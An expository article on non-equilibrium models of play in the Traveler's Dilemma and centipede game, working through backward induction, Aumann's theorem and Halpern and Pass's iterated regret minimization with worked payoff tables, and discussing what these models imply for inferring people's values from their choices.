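# Non-equilibrium models of human choice in games, and what they imply for inferring people's values

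## What do the Traveler's Dilemma and the centipede game show about equilibrium reasoning?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. A game has players, strategies and payoffs. A strategy is a complete plan for every choice a player may face, and a payoff is a number that measures how much a player likes an outcome. To predict play, economists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only their own. In some simple games people regularly choose something else, so researchers have developed non-equilibrium models, in which players' beliefs about one another need not be correct. These models also matter for inferring people's values from their choices, because that inference needs some assumption about how values lead to choices.

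The economists Robert Rosenthal and Kaushik Basu introduced two games that are central to this debate, Rosenthal what is now called the centipede game in 1981 and Basu the Traveler's Dilemma in 1994. In each game, a chain of small, apparently sensible steps of reasoning leads to a prediction that few people find believable.

### The Traveler's Dilemma

An airline has damaged two travelers' identical luggage and offers to compensate them. Each writes down a claim, in whole dollars from 2 to 100, without consulting the other. If the claims match, both travelers receive that amount. If they differ, the airline treats the lower claim as the true price. It pays that price plus a reward *p* to the traveler who made the lower claim, and that price minus *p* to the other. In Basu's original version *p* = 2, so travelers who claim 46 and 100 receive 48 and 44. The table gives one traveler's payoff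 for a few possible claims.

| Own claim | Other claims 100 | Other claims 99 | Other claims 98 | Other claims 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 0 |
| 99 | 101 | 99 | 96 | 0 |
| 98 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A best response is the strategy that pays most against a given choice by the other player. Suppose the other traveler claims *m*, which is above 2. Matching the claim pays *m*, and claiming more pays *m* − *p*. Claiming one dollar less pays *m* − 1 + *p*, which is more than *m* whenever *p* is greater than 1, and claims lower than that pay less. The best response to 100 is therefore 99, the best response to 99 is 98, and so on. The best response to 2 is 2, because no lower claim is allowed and a higher one pays only 2 − *p*. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore (2, 2), since no other pair of claims are best responses to each other.

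This argument holds for any *p* greater than 1. The equilibrium is the same whether the reward is 2 dollars or 40 dollars, although a traveler who claims too much loses far more when it is 40. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Iterated Regret Minimization*, count this insensitivity against the standard theory, since people's claims do vary with *p*.

The prediction has support besides Nash equilibrium. One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays more whatever the other player does. If the travelers could claim only 2 or 3, then 2 would strictly dominate 3, because it pays 4 instead of 3 against a claim of 3, and 2 instead of 0 against a claim of 2. This smaller game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a traveler can choose without guessing what the other will do. In the full game, the best claim depends on the other traveler's claim, because a traveler who faces a claim of 4 or more does better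 by claiming something above 2.

The full game does have weak dominance, where one strategy never pays less than another and sometimes pays more. As the table suggests, 99 weakly dominates 100 because it earns more against 100 and 99, and the same against everything lower. A traveler can therefore cross out 100. At first 98 does not dominate 99, since 99 is the better reply to 100. But once both travelers have crossed out 100, 98 weakly dominates 99, so they can cross out 99 too. Theorists call this procedure iterated deletion, and after 98 deletions it leaves only 2.

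Halpern and Pass repeat a textbook objection to iterating weak dominance. Players drop a weakly dominated strategy because the other player might do anything, yet each later round assumes that he will certainly avoid the strategies already dropped. Rationalizability, introduced by Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce, avoids this difficulty. It deletes a strategy only if no belief about the other player's remaining strategies would make it a best response. This rule deletes a claim of 100. For any belief about the other player's claim, let *h* be the highest claim with positive probability. If *h* is 100, then 99 has a higher expected payoff than 100. If *h* is lower, then claiming *h* does better than claiming 100, since it earns *p* more against *h* and the same against anything below. The same reasoning then removes 99, and so on until only 2 remains.

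Basu wanted this result. In the 1994 paper, as quoted in Futility Closet's *The Traveler's Dilemma* (2013), he saw "something very rational about rejecting (2, 2)" and expecting one's opponent to do the same. He aimed to explain how players could reject it even when their rationality is common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other is rational, knows that the other knows this, and so on. In Scientific American's *The Traveler's Dilemma*, Basu later described his aims more broadly, saying he had meant to contest the narrow view of rational behavior held by economists and many political scientists, to challenge the presumption that selfish choices make an economy run efficiently, and to bring out a logical paradox.

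Assuming that both travelers will choose large numbers does not resolve the paradox. Suppose two clever and entirely selfish travelers both assume that people like them claim something from 90 to 99. Against every number in that range, 98 does at least as well as 99, so neither should claim 99, and the same reasoning then rules out the rest of the range. Basu concluded that the "large numbers" a ruthless player might choose cannot form a well-defined set. He would himself claim about 95 and expect something similar from the other traveler, but he admitted that he did not know how to formalize this reasoning.

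### The centipede game

In the Traveler's Dilemma, both players choose once, at the same time. In the centipede game, they take turns, and the player whose turn it is can stop the game or pass. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, 2016) gives the two conditions that create the tension between stopping and passing. A player earns more by stopping at a later turn of their own than by stopping now, which is a reason to pass. But if they pass and the opponent stops at the next turn, they earn less than if they had stopped, which is a reason to stop now.

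A version with linear payoffs makes the calculation easy. A player who stops in round *t* receives *t*, and the other player receives *t* − *p*, where the penalty *p* is again greater than 1. In the last round the player with the move can only stop. With four rounds and *p* = 2 the game looks like this, with Player 1's payoff first in each pair:

```
Round 1         Round 2         Round 3         Round 4
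Player 1 -pass-> Player 2 -pass-> Player 1 -pass-> Player 2
   |               |               |               |
  stop            stop            stop            stop
   |               |               |               |
(1, -1)         (0, 2)          (3, 1)          (2, 4)
```

Backward induction solves a game of successive moves from the last move to the first. If play reaches round 4, Player 2 stops and Player 1 receives 2. Player 1 can get 3 by stopping in round 3, so he stops there. Player 2 foresees this in round 2 and also stops, because stopping gives him 2 and passing gives him 1. In round 1, Player 1 therefore gets 1 by stopping and 0 by passing, so he stops immediately. The players finish with 1 and −1, although both would be better off if the game ended in round 3 or round 4. The same result holds for a game of any length and any penalty *p* greater than 1, because a player in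 round *t* gets *t* by stopping and only *t* + 1 − *p* if the other player stops in the next round.

Rosenthal's own game, from *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox* (Rosenthal, 1981), has the same structure and ten moves. His figures correspond to final payoffs of (8, 8) if Player 1 stops at the ninth move, (7, 11) if Player 2 stops at the tenth and (10, 10) if neither ever stops. Under backward induction, both players again stop at their first opportunity. Rosenthal pointed out that the game has other Nash equilibria, which differ in what the players plan to do at later moves, but Player 1 stops immediately in all of them.

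### When passing is the better reply

Each comparison above treats the opponent's next move as certain. Suppose instead that Player 1, in round 1 of the four-round game, thinks Player 2 will pass in round 2 with probability *q*. Passing now and stopping in round 3 gives him an expected payoff of 3*q*, while stopping now gives him 1 for certain, so passing is better when *q* is above one third. For a general penalty *p*, with at least two rounds still to come, the threshold is (*p* − 1)/(*p* + 1), which rises to 0.8 for a penalty of 9. So the size of the penalty, which has no effect on the equilibrium, has a large effect on what a sensible person should do when unsure of the opponent. This calculation doesn't assume that Player 1 is generous or makes a mistake.

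Rosenthal thought that players in such games should reason in just this way, assigning probabilities to an opponent's future moves, as if they were lottery outcomes, and then working backward. He argued for this with a shorter game. Player 1 can take *x* dollars for certain or hand the move to Player 2, who chooses whether both get nothing or Player 1 gets a million dollars and Player 2 gets one dollar. A self-interested Player 2 would take the dollar, so by backward induction Player 1 should turn down any *x* below a million. The people Rosenthal asked would always settle for less, even when he told them that Player 2 was a very sensible person. Doubt about the opponent makes people cautious in this game, though in the centipede game it can make them bold enough to keep playing.

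Rosenthal's calculation for the ten-move game shows how a little doubt accumulates. He supposed, for illustration, that each player takes the better of two moves with probability 0.5 + 0.4*D*, up to a maximum of 1, where *D* is the difference in payoff between them. At the last move, Player 2 gains 1 by stopping, so he stops with probability 0.9. At the move before, Player 1 gets 8 by stopping and expects 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3 from passing, so he stops with probability 0.78. One move earlier, Player 2 compares 9 from stopping with 0.78 × 8 + 0.22 × 11 = 8.66 from passing. The advantage of stopping has shrunk from 1 to 0.7 to 0.34. Further back, the probability of passing keeps rising, and it reaches one before the calculation gets to the first move. Rosenthal did not defend this particular formula and conceded that his method gives no rule for choosing the probabilities. But a small chance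 of error at the end can overturn the prediction at the beginning as long as players expect errors that lose more to be rarer than errors that lose less.

### Aumann's theorem and its limits

The best-known defense of backward induction is a theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995). If a game has perfect information, meaning that every player sees all earlier moves, and the players' rationality is common knowledge, then play reaches the backward induction outcome. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) sets out the underlying model. Each player divides a set of possible states into groups. He knows his own strategy and which group contains the actual state, but not which state it is.

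The four-round game shows why the theorem requires players to know what other players know. In round 3, Player 1 stops simply because he is rational. For Player 2 to stop in round 2, he must also know that Player 1 would be rational in round 3. For Player 1 to stop in round 1, he must know that Player 2 is rational and has that knowledge. Each additional round adds another layer of knowledge. However, *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction* (Balkenborg and Winter) shows that each player needs to know only that players are rational at later decision points, whatever happened at earlier ones. For the centipede game in particular, *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) derives the immediate stop from common knowledge, at the start, that players will choose rationally at the decision points that play actually reaches.

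The theorem assumes that the players have common knowledge of rationality. It gives no reason to believe that real players have it, and it does not show that a rational player without it ought to stop. If someone passes in round 1, it follows only that the players lacked this common knowledge. Both may still be perfectly rational, but one may be unsure what the other believes about him.

Theorists also dispute what the theorem means. Ken Binmore argued that rational players need not keep to their backward induction strategies once somebody has departed from the expected path. If Player 2 ever gets to move in the centipede game, he has just watched Player 1 do what backward induction rules out, and he may reasonably wonder what Player 1 will do next. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proved that common knowledge of rationality does not imply the backward induction solution. Halpern (2016),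 in *Substantive rationality and backward induction*, traced the contradiction between Aumann's and Stalnaker's results to their different interpretations of the phrase "if the player were to reach this point", and built a model in which both results hold under suitable assumptions. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a surprising move should change a player's opinion of his opponent, and it seems hard to insist that it never should.

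The corresponding result for games with simultaneous moves is less contentious. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* credits Bernheim and Pearce with showing that players whose rationality is common knowledge choose strategies that survive iterated deletion of strictly dominated ones. In the Traveler's Dilemma, only a claim of 2 again survives, provided that a claim can be dominated by a random mixture of other claims. Basu accepted the logic but questioned the premise. In a sidebar to his Scientific American article, he compared common knowledge of rationality to the set of all sets, which mathematicians once took for granted and then had to give up. Adam Brandenburger replied in Scientific American's *What is rational and what is irrational?* that the players' rationality is far from enough to yield Nash equilibrium, so high claims conflict with Nash equilibrium but not with game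 theory as a whole. Brandenburger's reply is logically correct, since a traveler who expects a claim of 98 and answers with 97 is maximizing his payoff. But Basu's complaint is a fair objection to the common practice of using the equilibrium as a forecast, because the forecast of 2 requires 98 layers of reasoning about the other person and fails if a few of them are missing.

An observer who assumes equilibrium when people are not playing it will misread what they want, by attributing to their values choices that came from their beliefs. Someone who sees Player 1 pass in the first round of the centipede game and assumes equilibrium play has to conclude that Player 1 wants something besides his own payoff, perhaps a good result for the other player. But a selfish Player 1 who thinks there is an even chance that his opponent will pass would also pass. The mistake is realistic, since few people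 stop at the first move, and Iriberri and colleagues found that altruism and similar preferences explained very little of the non-equilibrium play in their experiment. In the Traveler's Dilemma, a claim of 100 does suggest another motive or an error, because no belief about the other traveler makes it the best way to earn money. A claim of 97 doesn't suggest either, because some beliefs do make it the best way.

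## How does iterated regret minimization select a strategy?

A traveler who expects a claim of 98 has a good reason to claim 97, but many travelers have no firm expectation about what a stranger will do. Iterated regret minimization, which Halpern and Pass proposed, gives 97 for these travelers too. It starts from minimax regret, an older rule for choosing under uncertainty, deletes every strategy that does badly by that rule, and then applies the rule again to the remaining strategies.

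### Minimax regret for one person

The economist Jürg Niehans in 1948 and the statistician Leonard Savage in 1951 independently proposed minimax regret. The rule suits a person who can list the possible states of the world but doesn't know how likely each one is. Suppose a fruit seller must buy 10, 20 or 30 crates at $2 each and can sell them for $4 each. Customers will want 10, 20 or 30 crates, and unsold fruit is worthless. Each cell of the table gives the seller's profit, with the regret in parentheses.

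| Crates bought | Customers want 10 | Customers want 20 | Customers want 30 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 (0) | 20 (20) | 20 (40) | 40 |
| 20 | 0 (20) | 40 (0) | 40 (20) | 20 |
| 30 | −20 (40) | 20 (20) | 60 (0) | 40 |

Regret is the best profit available at a given level of demand minus the profit the seller makes. If customers want 30 crates, a seller who bought 10 makes $20 but could have made $60, so the regret is $40. Minimax regret selects 20 crates because that purchase never causes a regret above $20, while either of the other purchases can cause a regret of $40.

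A more familiar cautious rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst payoff is highest. Here that is 10 crates, which guarantee a profit of 20. The lecture chapter *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* associates maximin with a pessimist who fears a bad outcome, and minimax regret with someone who wants to avoid a serious mistake. In the Traveler's Dilemma with *p* = 2, a maximin player claims 2, because that claim always pays at least 2 while any higher claim could pay 0. A player who minimizes regret claims almost 100, as the calculation for that game will show.

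Regret also depends on which options are available. If the supplier has only 20 crates, the best possible profit when customers want 30 falls from 60 to 40. Buying 10 and buying 20 then both have a largest regret of 20, so the rule no longer ranks one above the other, even though the profit from each hasn't changed. This matters once a procedure starts deleting options.

### From states of the world to opponents

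Halpern and Pass apply the rule to games by treating the other players' strategies as the possible states. Vravosinos, in *Regret blame and division of responsibility in games*, calls this the single-agent regret approach, because it treats another person's choice in the same way as the fruit seller's uncertain demand. The player assigns no probabilities to the opponent's choices. The lecture chapter describes this as if the opponent learned your choice and then picked whatever would make you regret it most.

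Formally, let *S_i* be the set of player *i*'s strategies that are still in play, *S_-i* the set of combinations of remaining strategies for everyone else, and *u_i*(*a*, *b*) player *i*'s payoff from strategy *a* when the others choose *b*.

```
regret(a | b) = [max of u_i(a', b) over all a' in S_i] - u_i(a, b)
regret(a)     = max of regret(a | b) over all b in S_-i
RM_i(S)       = the strategies in S_i for which regret(a) is smallest
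```

Halpern and Pass call *RM* a deletion operator. The first round applies it to every player at the same time, and each later round applies it to the strategies that remain. A strategy survives iterated regret minimization if it survives every round. Some later papers, including *A plausibility model for Iterated Eliminating Regret-Dominated Strategies algorithm* (Bobbio, 2017), use a different name for the same procedure.

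Halpern and Pass prove that this process always leaves every player with at least one strategy. In a finite game, each round keeps the strategies with the smallest value of regret(*a*), so it can never delete them all. Because a finite set can shrink only a finite number of times, eventually a round deletes nothing. The remaining strategies are then a fixed point, meaning that further rounds would leave them unchanged.

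The theorem does not guarantee that only one strategy remains, or that the survivors are best responses to each other. It also applies to a procedure that, in each round, deletes every strategy that fails the test. The lecture chapter shows that the order of deletion matters, using a game in which Player 1 chooses the row and Player 2 the column.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 0, 3 |
| B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

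The largest regrets are 1 for T, 2 for B, 2 for L and 1 for R. Deleting B and L together leaves the outcome (T, R). If only L is deleted first, Player 1 faces R for certain, and B yields 1 against R while T yields 0. The next deletion then removes T, leaving (B, R). By contrast, iterated deletion of strictly dominated strategies in a finite game reaches the same result in any order.

### The Traveler's Dilemma with a reward of 2

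Suppose *p* is 2, one traveler claims *s*, and the other claims *m*. If *m* is lower than *s*, the first traveler receives *m* − 2 but could have received *m* + 1 by undercutting *m* by a dollar, so the regret is 3. If *m* is 2, the first traveler cannot undercut it, so the regret is only 2. If the claims match, the regret is at most 1. If *m* is higher than *s*, the first traveler receives *s* + 2 but could have received *m* + 1, so the regret is *m* − *s* − 1. This regret is highest when *m* is 100, where it equals 99 − *s*.

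The largest regret of a claim *s* is therefore 3 or 99 − *s*, whichever is greater. It is 97 for a claim of 2, 49 for a claim of 50, 4 for a claim of 95, and 3 for each claim from 96 to 100. The first round keeps those last five claims and deletes the rest, including 2, the only claim made in the Nash equilibrium.

In the second round, both travelers choose claims from 96 to 100. The table gives the regret of each claim against each of the other traveler's remaining claims.

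| Own claim | Other claims 96 | Other claims 97 | Other claims 98 | Other claims 99 | Other claims 100 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 97 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 98 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 99 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Only 97 survives, because its largest regret is 2 dollars, while that of every other remaining claim is 3. A traveler who claims 96 would miss out on 3 dollars if the other claims 100. A traveler who claims 98 or more would miss out on 3 dollars if the other claims 97, because claiming 96 would have paid 98 instead of 95.

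But the prediction of exactly 97 depends on leaving deleted claims out of the regret calculation. When the other traveler claims 96, the best reply in the full game is 95, which pays 97. Claiming 97 pays 94, so its regret there is 3. The table shows 2 because the first round deleted 95, and the best remaining reply is 96. If deleted claims still counted as alternatives, all five claims would keep a largest regret of 3, and the process would stop with 96 to 100. Renou and Schlag, who apply regret to games without iterating, place no restriction on the player's own alternatives. The prediction of a claim in the high nineties is therefore robust, but predicting exactly 97 requires travelers to stop regretting options they have already ruled out. That seems a strange requirement, since the airline would still accept a claim of 95. What a player could believe that would justify the procedure is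 a separate and harder question.

### Larger rewards

The same method works for other whole-number values of *p*. The regret from claiming too much becomes 2*p* − 1, the difference in payoff between undercutting the other traveler by a dollar and being undercut. The regret from claiming too little is still at most 99 − *s*. If *p* is at most 48, the first round keeps every claim from 100 − 2*p* to 100, and each of these has a largest regret of 2*p* − 1.

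In the second round, the lowest surviving claim, *L*, still has a regret of 99 − *L*, or 2*p* − 1, if the other traveler claims 100. Any claim of *L* + 2 or more has the same regret if the other claims *L* + 1, because claiming *L* would have paid *L* + *p* instead of *L* + 1 − *p*. The claim *L* + 1 has a regret of *p* against *L* and *p* − 1 against an identical claim, and its largest regret is 98 − *L*, or 2*p* − 2, against 100. It is therefore the only survivor, and the predicted claim is 101 − 2*p*. Each extra dollar of reward lowers the prediction by two dollars, whereas the Nash equilibrium stays at 2.

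The lowest claims need separate treatment, because nobody can undercut a claim of 2. A traveler who claims 3 against 2 receives 2 − *p* instead of 2, so the regret is *p* and not 2*p* − 1. Claiming 3 against 100 gives a regret of 96, so the largest regret for a claim of 3 is *p* or 96, whichever is greater. The largest regret for a claim of 2 is 97, which occurs against 100. When *p* is 49 or more, every claim of 4 or higher has a largest regret of at least 97. A claim of 3 is therefore the only survivor for every *p* from 49 to 96. At 97, the claims 2 and 3 tie in the first round, and 2 wins the second because it strictly dominates 3. Above 97, only a claim of 2 survives the first round.

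| *p* | Claim that survives |
|---|---|
| 2 | 97 |
| 10 | 81 |
| 25 | 51 |
| 48 | 5 |
| 49 to 96 | 3 |
| 97 or more | 2 |

In the 2013 preprint, and in an earlier conference paper from 2009, Halpern and Pass say instead that the claim falls to 2 once *p* reaches 50. The worked example in both texts also has a misprint, giving the formula 100 − 2*p* + 1 for *p* ≥ 50. That formula gives a claim of 1 at *p* = 50, which the airline doesn't allow, so the condition should refer to smaller rewards. Neither error affects the theory much. In the abstract of the 2012 journal version (*Games and Economic Behavior*), Halpern and Pass claim only a qualitative match with experiments, and the prediction still falls steadily as the reward rises.

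### The centipede game

In the linear centipede game with ten rounds and a penalty of 4, for example, a player who stops in round *t* receives *t* and the other receives *t* − 4. Player 2 moves in the even rounds and must stop in round 10 if play gets that far. To apply regret minimization, Halpern and Pass treat the game as if each player chose a stopping round in advance.

A player can regret passing for too long. If the opponent stops in round *t*, the player receives *t* − 4 but could have received *t* − 1 by stopping one round earlier, so the regret is 3. A player can also regret stopping too soon. If Player 1 stops in round *s* and Player 2 was going to wait until round 10, Player 1 could have waited until round 9, so the regret is 9 − *s*. Player 1's largest regret is therefore 8, 6 or 4 for stopping in round 1, 3 or 5 respectively, and 3 for stopping in round 7, stopping in round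 9 or never stopping. Those last three plans survive. For Player 2, stopping in round 8 and stopping in round 10 survive.

In the second round of deletion, Player 1 knows that Player 2 will not stop before round 8. Stopping in round 7 gives Player 1 a certain payoff of 7, and the most he could have had is 9, so the regret is at most 2. Waiting longer still risks a regret of 3, because Player 2 might stop in round 8 and leave Player 1 with 4 instead of 7. Player 1 therefore stops in round 7. Player 2 plans to stop in round 8, where he risks a regret of 2 if Player 1 was never going to stop. Waiting until round 10 risks a regret of 3. (Halpern and Pass leave Player 1's plan of never stopping out of their list of first-round survivors, but the second round removes it in any case.)

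The game ends in round 7 with payoffs of 7 and 3. Under backward induction, it ends in round 1 with payoffs of 1 and −3. The regret-based prediction also depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 8, Player 1 would stop in round 3. If deleted options still counted as alternatives, Player 2 would keep both of his plans, but Player 1 would still stop in round 7. The claim of 97, by contrast, depends on ignoring deleted options.

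The prediction is less definite when the penalty is an odd number. Each player moves every other round, so the gain missed by stopping too soon is always an even number, while the regret from passing for too long is *p* − 1. With an even penalty, the earliest surviving stop can miss a gain of at most *p* − 2, so it has the lowest maximum regret in the second round of deletion. With an odd penalty, it can miss a gain of exactly *p* − 1, so every surviving plan has the same maximum regret and no more plans are deleted. In a ten-round game with a penalty of 3, play could end in round 7, 8, 9 or 10.

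The number of rounds also matters, because it determines who moves last. In a game of nine rounds with a penalty of 4, Player 2 stops in round 6. Halpern and Pass show that one stopping round remains for each player when the number of rounds and the penalty are both even, and that several remain when both are odd. This difference comes from whole-number payoffs and alternating turns, so it probably has little to do with how people think. A person who hardly notices whether the penalty is 3 or 4 is unlikely to behave very differently in the two games.

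Halpern and Pass also consider payoffs that grow exponentially. In the conference version of their paper, a player who stops in round *t* receives 2^*t* + 1, and the other player receives 2^(*t* − 1). Passing for too long leads to a regret of only 1 at every stage. For example, if the opponent stops in round 4, a player receives 8 but could have had 9 by stopping in round 3. Stopping a full turn too soon leads to a regret of at least 6, which doubles with each round. Players who minimize regret therefore keep passing until the last turn on which stopping is worthwhile. In a ten-round game, Player 1 stops in round 9, with payoffs of 513 and 256. Stopping in round 1 would have given them 3 and 1.

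### Prices, bargaining and auctions

In Halpern and Pass's version of Bertrand competition, two firms with no production costs each set a whole-dollar price of up to 200 dollars. Customers buy 100 units from the cheaper firm, or 50 from each if the prices are equal. Competition drives the equilibrium price almost to zero. Halpern and Pass list equilibria at prices of 0 and 1, and a price of 2 is also an equilibrium, since a firm earns 100 dollars whether it matches that price or undercuts it to 1.

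A firm that charges *n* can regret charging too little or too much. If its rival charges 200, the firm could have earned 100 × (199 − *n*) more by charging 199. If its rival undercuts it by a dollar, the firm sells nothing, but could have earned 100 × (*n* − 2) by charging *n* − 2. These regrets balance near the middle of the price range, where prices of 100 and 101 have the smallest maximum regret, 9,900, and so survive the first round. In the second round, 100 earns more than 101 against either price, so both firms charge 100.

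In the Nash bargaining game, two players each ask for a whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, and they receive what they asked for only if the total is no more than 100. Every exact division of the 100 dollars is a Nash equilibrium, and John Nash used additional axioms to single out the equal split. The largest regret of asking for *x* is the greater of 100 − *x*, if the other player asked for nothing, and *x* − 1, if the request was one dollar too high. Requests of 50 and 51 tie for the lowest value, 50, so both survive the first round. The second round leaves only 50, because when 50 and 51 are the only requests left, the players receive money only if both ask for 50.

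This equal split assumes that a player's payoff is the amount of money they receive. Halpern and Pass point out that with other payoffs, the players may ask for too little or too much in total. Suppose money matters less to people the more they have, so that the payoff from *x* dollars is the square root of *x*. Requests of 25 and 26 dollars then tie with a largest regret of 5, and the second round selects 26, which leaves 48 dollars unclaimed. Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so the prediction depends on how much more a person values one outcome than another, as well as on which they prefer.

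In asymmetric matching pennies, iterated regret minimization also differs sharply from equilibrium. Player 1 chooses the row.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| a | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| b | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Player 1 wants to match and Player 2 wants to avoid a match. In the only Nash equilibrium, Player 1 chooses each row half the time, even though matching on a gives Player 1 a payoff of 320, and Player 2 chooses b with probability 0.875. Under minimax regret, the 320 directly affects Player 1's choice. Player 1's largest possible regret is 40 for a and 280 for b, so the first round deletes b. Player 2's largest possible regret is 40 for either option, so both survive. Since Player 1 is now certain to choose a, the second round selects b for Player 2, and the outcome is (a, b).

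The procedure agrees with standard theory whenever a player has a dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative whatever the others do. A dominant action never causes regret and every other action can, so a single round deletes all the non-dominant actions. Both players therefore defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true valuation is dominant and so minimizes regret.

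In a first-price auction the winner pays their own bid, and no bid is dominant. Halpern and Pass extend their definition to such games, in which players have private information, by averaging a strategy's largest regret over what the other players' private information might be. Suppose a bidder values the item at *v* and bids *b*. If a bid of 1 would have won, the bidder's regret is *b* − 1. If a rival bids slightly more than *b*, the bidder loses an item that was still worth buying, and the regret is up to *v* − *b* − 1. Bidding half of *v* minimizes the larger of these two regrets. This bid doesn't depend on the number of rivals or on how much they value the item.

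### When players can randomize

All of these calculations use pure strategies, in which a player chooses a single action. A player using a mixed strategy instead chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities, and the strategy's regret is calculated from expected payoffs. Halpern and Pass show that in the first round, a mixed strategy needs to be checked only against each of the opponent's pure strategies. Randomization by the opponent cannot raise the largest regret, because a single reply to a randomizing opponent can never do better on average than a separate best reply to each of the opponent's actions.

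A player can reduce their own regret by randomizing. Suppose two players each receive 3 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing otherwise. Among pure strategies, a has a maximum regret of 1 and b has a maximum regret of 3, so the procedure deletes b. But a player who chooses a with probability 3/4 and b with probability 1/4 has an expected regret of 0.75 whichever action the other player chooses. The best mixed strategy can therefore include actions that the pure-strategy procedure would delete in the first round.

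In the Traveler's Dilemma with *p* = 2, Halpern and Pass examine a mixed strategy that claims 100 with probability 1/2, 99 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving the probability at each step down. Its largest regret is slightly less than 3, which is lower than that of any single claim, but they show that no mixed strategy has a largest regret below 2.9. They do not calculate the best mixed strategy, and they think people are unlikely to use one that is so hard to compute. They do show that the best strategy makes claims of 90 or less under a third of the time, since each such claim gives up at least 9 dollars against a claim of 100 and the strategy's largest regret is below 3. Allowing mixed strategies therefore changes the prediction from a single claim of 97 to a spread of claims, mostly above 90.

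In asymmetric matching pennies, randomizing changes the prediction much more. If Player 1 chooses a with probability *q*, the expected regret is 280 × (1 − *q*) against a and 40 × *q* against b. These are equal when *q* is 0.875, so Player 1 chooses b with probability 0.125 (the preprint misprints this as 0.225). Player 2's payoffs are symmetric, so he minimizes regret by choosing each action half the time, whereas the pure version of the procedure had him choosing b for certain. In equilibrium, Player 1 chooses each action half the time and Player 2 favors one action. In ordinary matching pennies and in rock-paper-scissors, the mixed strategy that minimizes regret gives every action the same probability, as the equilibrium does.

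Firms competing on price can also lower their largest regret by randomizing. Halpern and Pass suggest choosing 80, 100, 120, 140 or 160 with equal probability, and say this keeps regret below 7,900. Direct calculation gives a largest regret of 8,200, when the rival charges 99 or 119, which is still well below the 9,900 of the best single price. Renou and Schlag likewise find that the best pricing strategy is to randomize over a spread of prices, which they consider consistent with the variation seen in experiments and real markets.

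Renou and Schlag, however, measure regret against a randomizing opponent differently. If the opponent tosses a fair coin in ordinary matching pennies, where a win pays 80 and a loss pays 40, either action pays 60 on average. Halpern and Pass assign a regret of 0, because no other strategy would have had a higher expected payoff. Renou and Schlag assign a regret of 20, because they compare the player's payoff after each toss with the 80 that the winning action would have paid. Halpern and Pass prove that the two measures give the same maximum regret if the opponent might use any strategy. After a round of deletion, this condition may no longer hold, and the measures can favor different strategies.

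The existence theorem also covers mixed strategies, but the simple argument about finite sets no longer works because there are infinitely many ways to randomize. Halpern and Pass instead rely on each round leaving a closed, bounded, nonempty set inside the previous one. A sequence of such sets always has at least one point in common. This proof does not show that the process ends after finitely many rounds, but they conjecture that it never needs more rounds than the largest number of actions any player has. The longest process in their examples with mixed strategies takes half that many.

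The pure and mixed versions are therefore different models of choice, and anyone who tests iterated regret minimization against data has to say which one they are testing. The predictions of a single claim, price or stopping round all come from the pure version, which is easier for a person to follow but assumes that the player never considers randomizing between strategies.

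## What must a player believe for iterated regret minimization to make sense?

If two travelers follow iterated regret minimization with a reward of 2, each claims 97 and receives 97. But a traveler who knew the other would claim 97 could claim 96 and receive 98. A traveler who learned that the other had followed the same procedure would therefore want to change their own claim.

The usual defense of iterated deletion, common knowledge of rationality, doesn't work for iterated regret minimization. It works for rationalizability because every surviving strategy is a best response to some belief about the other survivors. Strategies that survive iterated regret minimization need not meet that condition. Halpern and Pass point out that a deleted strategy can have less regret against the survivors than the survivors themselves have. In the traveler's dilemma, for example, the second round deletes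 96, but if the other traveler claims 97, claiming 96 has no regret and claiming 97 has a regret of 1. If both travelers knew the procedure and knew that both were following it, neither would have a reason to claim 97.

### Beliefs in order of priority

Halpern and Pass respond by giving each player a sequence of beliefs instead of one. They call the sequence a lexicographic belief because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match. Each belief in the sequence is a set of strategies that the other players might use.

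The player's primary belief is that the others could play any strategy. The secondary belief is that the others minimize regret while assuming nothing about how anyone else will play. The next belief is that the others also use a secondary belief to break ties, and so on. The player first finds the strategies that minimize regret under the primary belief, then uses each later belief only to break any remaining ties. Halpern and Pass explain this informally with probabilities. The player thinks it overwhelmingly likely that the others could do anything, gives a tiny probability *ε* to their being rational (which here means minimizing regret), and gives *ε*² to their being rational and also believing that others are.

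In the Traveler's Dilemma, the primary belief leaves the claims from 96 to 100 tied, each with a largest regret of 3. The secondary belief is that the other traveler will choose from these five claims. This breaks the tie in favor of 97, whose largest regret is now 2. The next belief is that the other traveler will claim exactly 97. The best reply would be 96, but the traveler has already rejected it because of a higher-priority belief. The traveler considers that the other might claim 97, but treats this as too unlikely to outweigh the risk of missing a larger payoff if the other claims 100.

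Halpern and Pass prove that only one sequence of beliefs meets these conditions, and that it selects exactly the strategies that survive iterated regret minimization. They still assume it is common knowledge that all players begin by considering every strategy.

But the sequence does not explain why players should stop treating deleted claims as alternatives. It gives a traveler reason to concentrate on the other traveler's claims from 96 to 100, but not to stop comparing his own claim with 95. The theorem therefore requires that players measure regret at each step only against the options they have not yet rejected.

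Halpern and Pass think their approach is most appealing for intelligent but inexperienced people who are playing a game for the first time. This restriction follows from the primary belief, because a traveler who has watched dozens of strangers claim 97 can hardly keep assuming that the next one might do anything.

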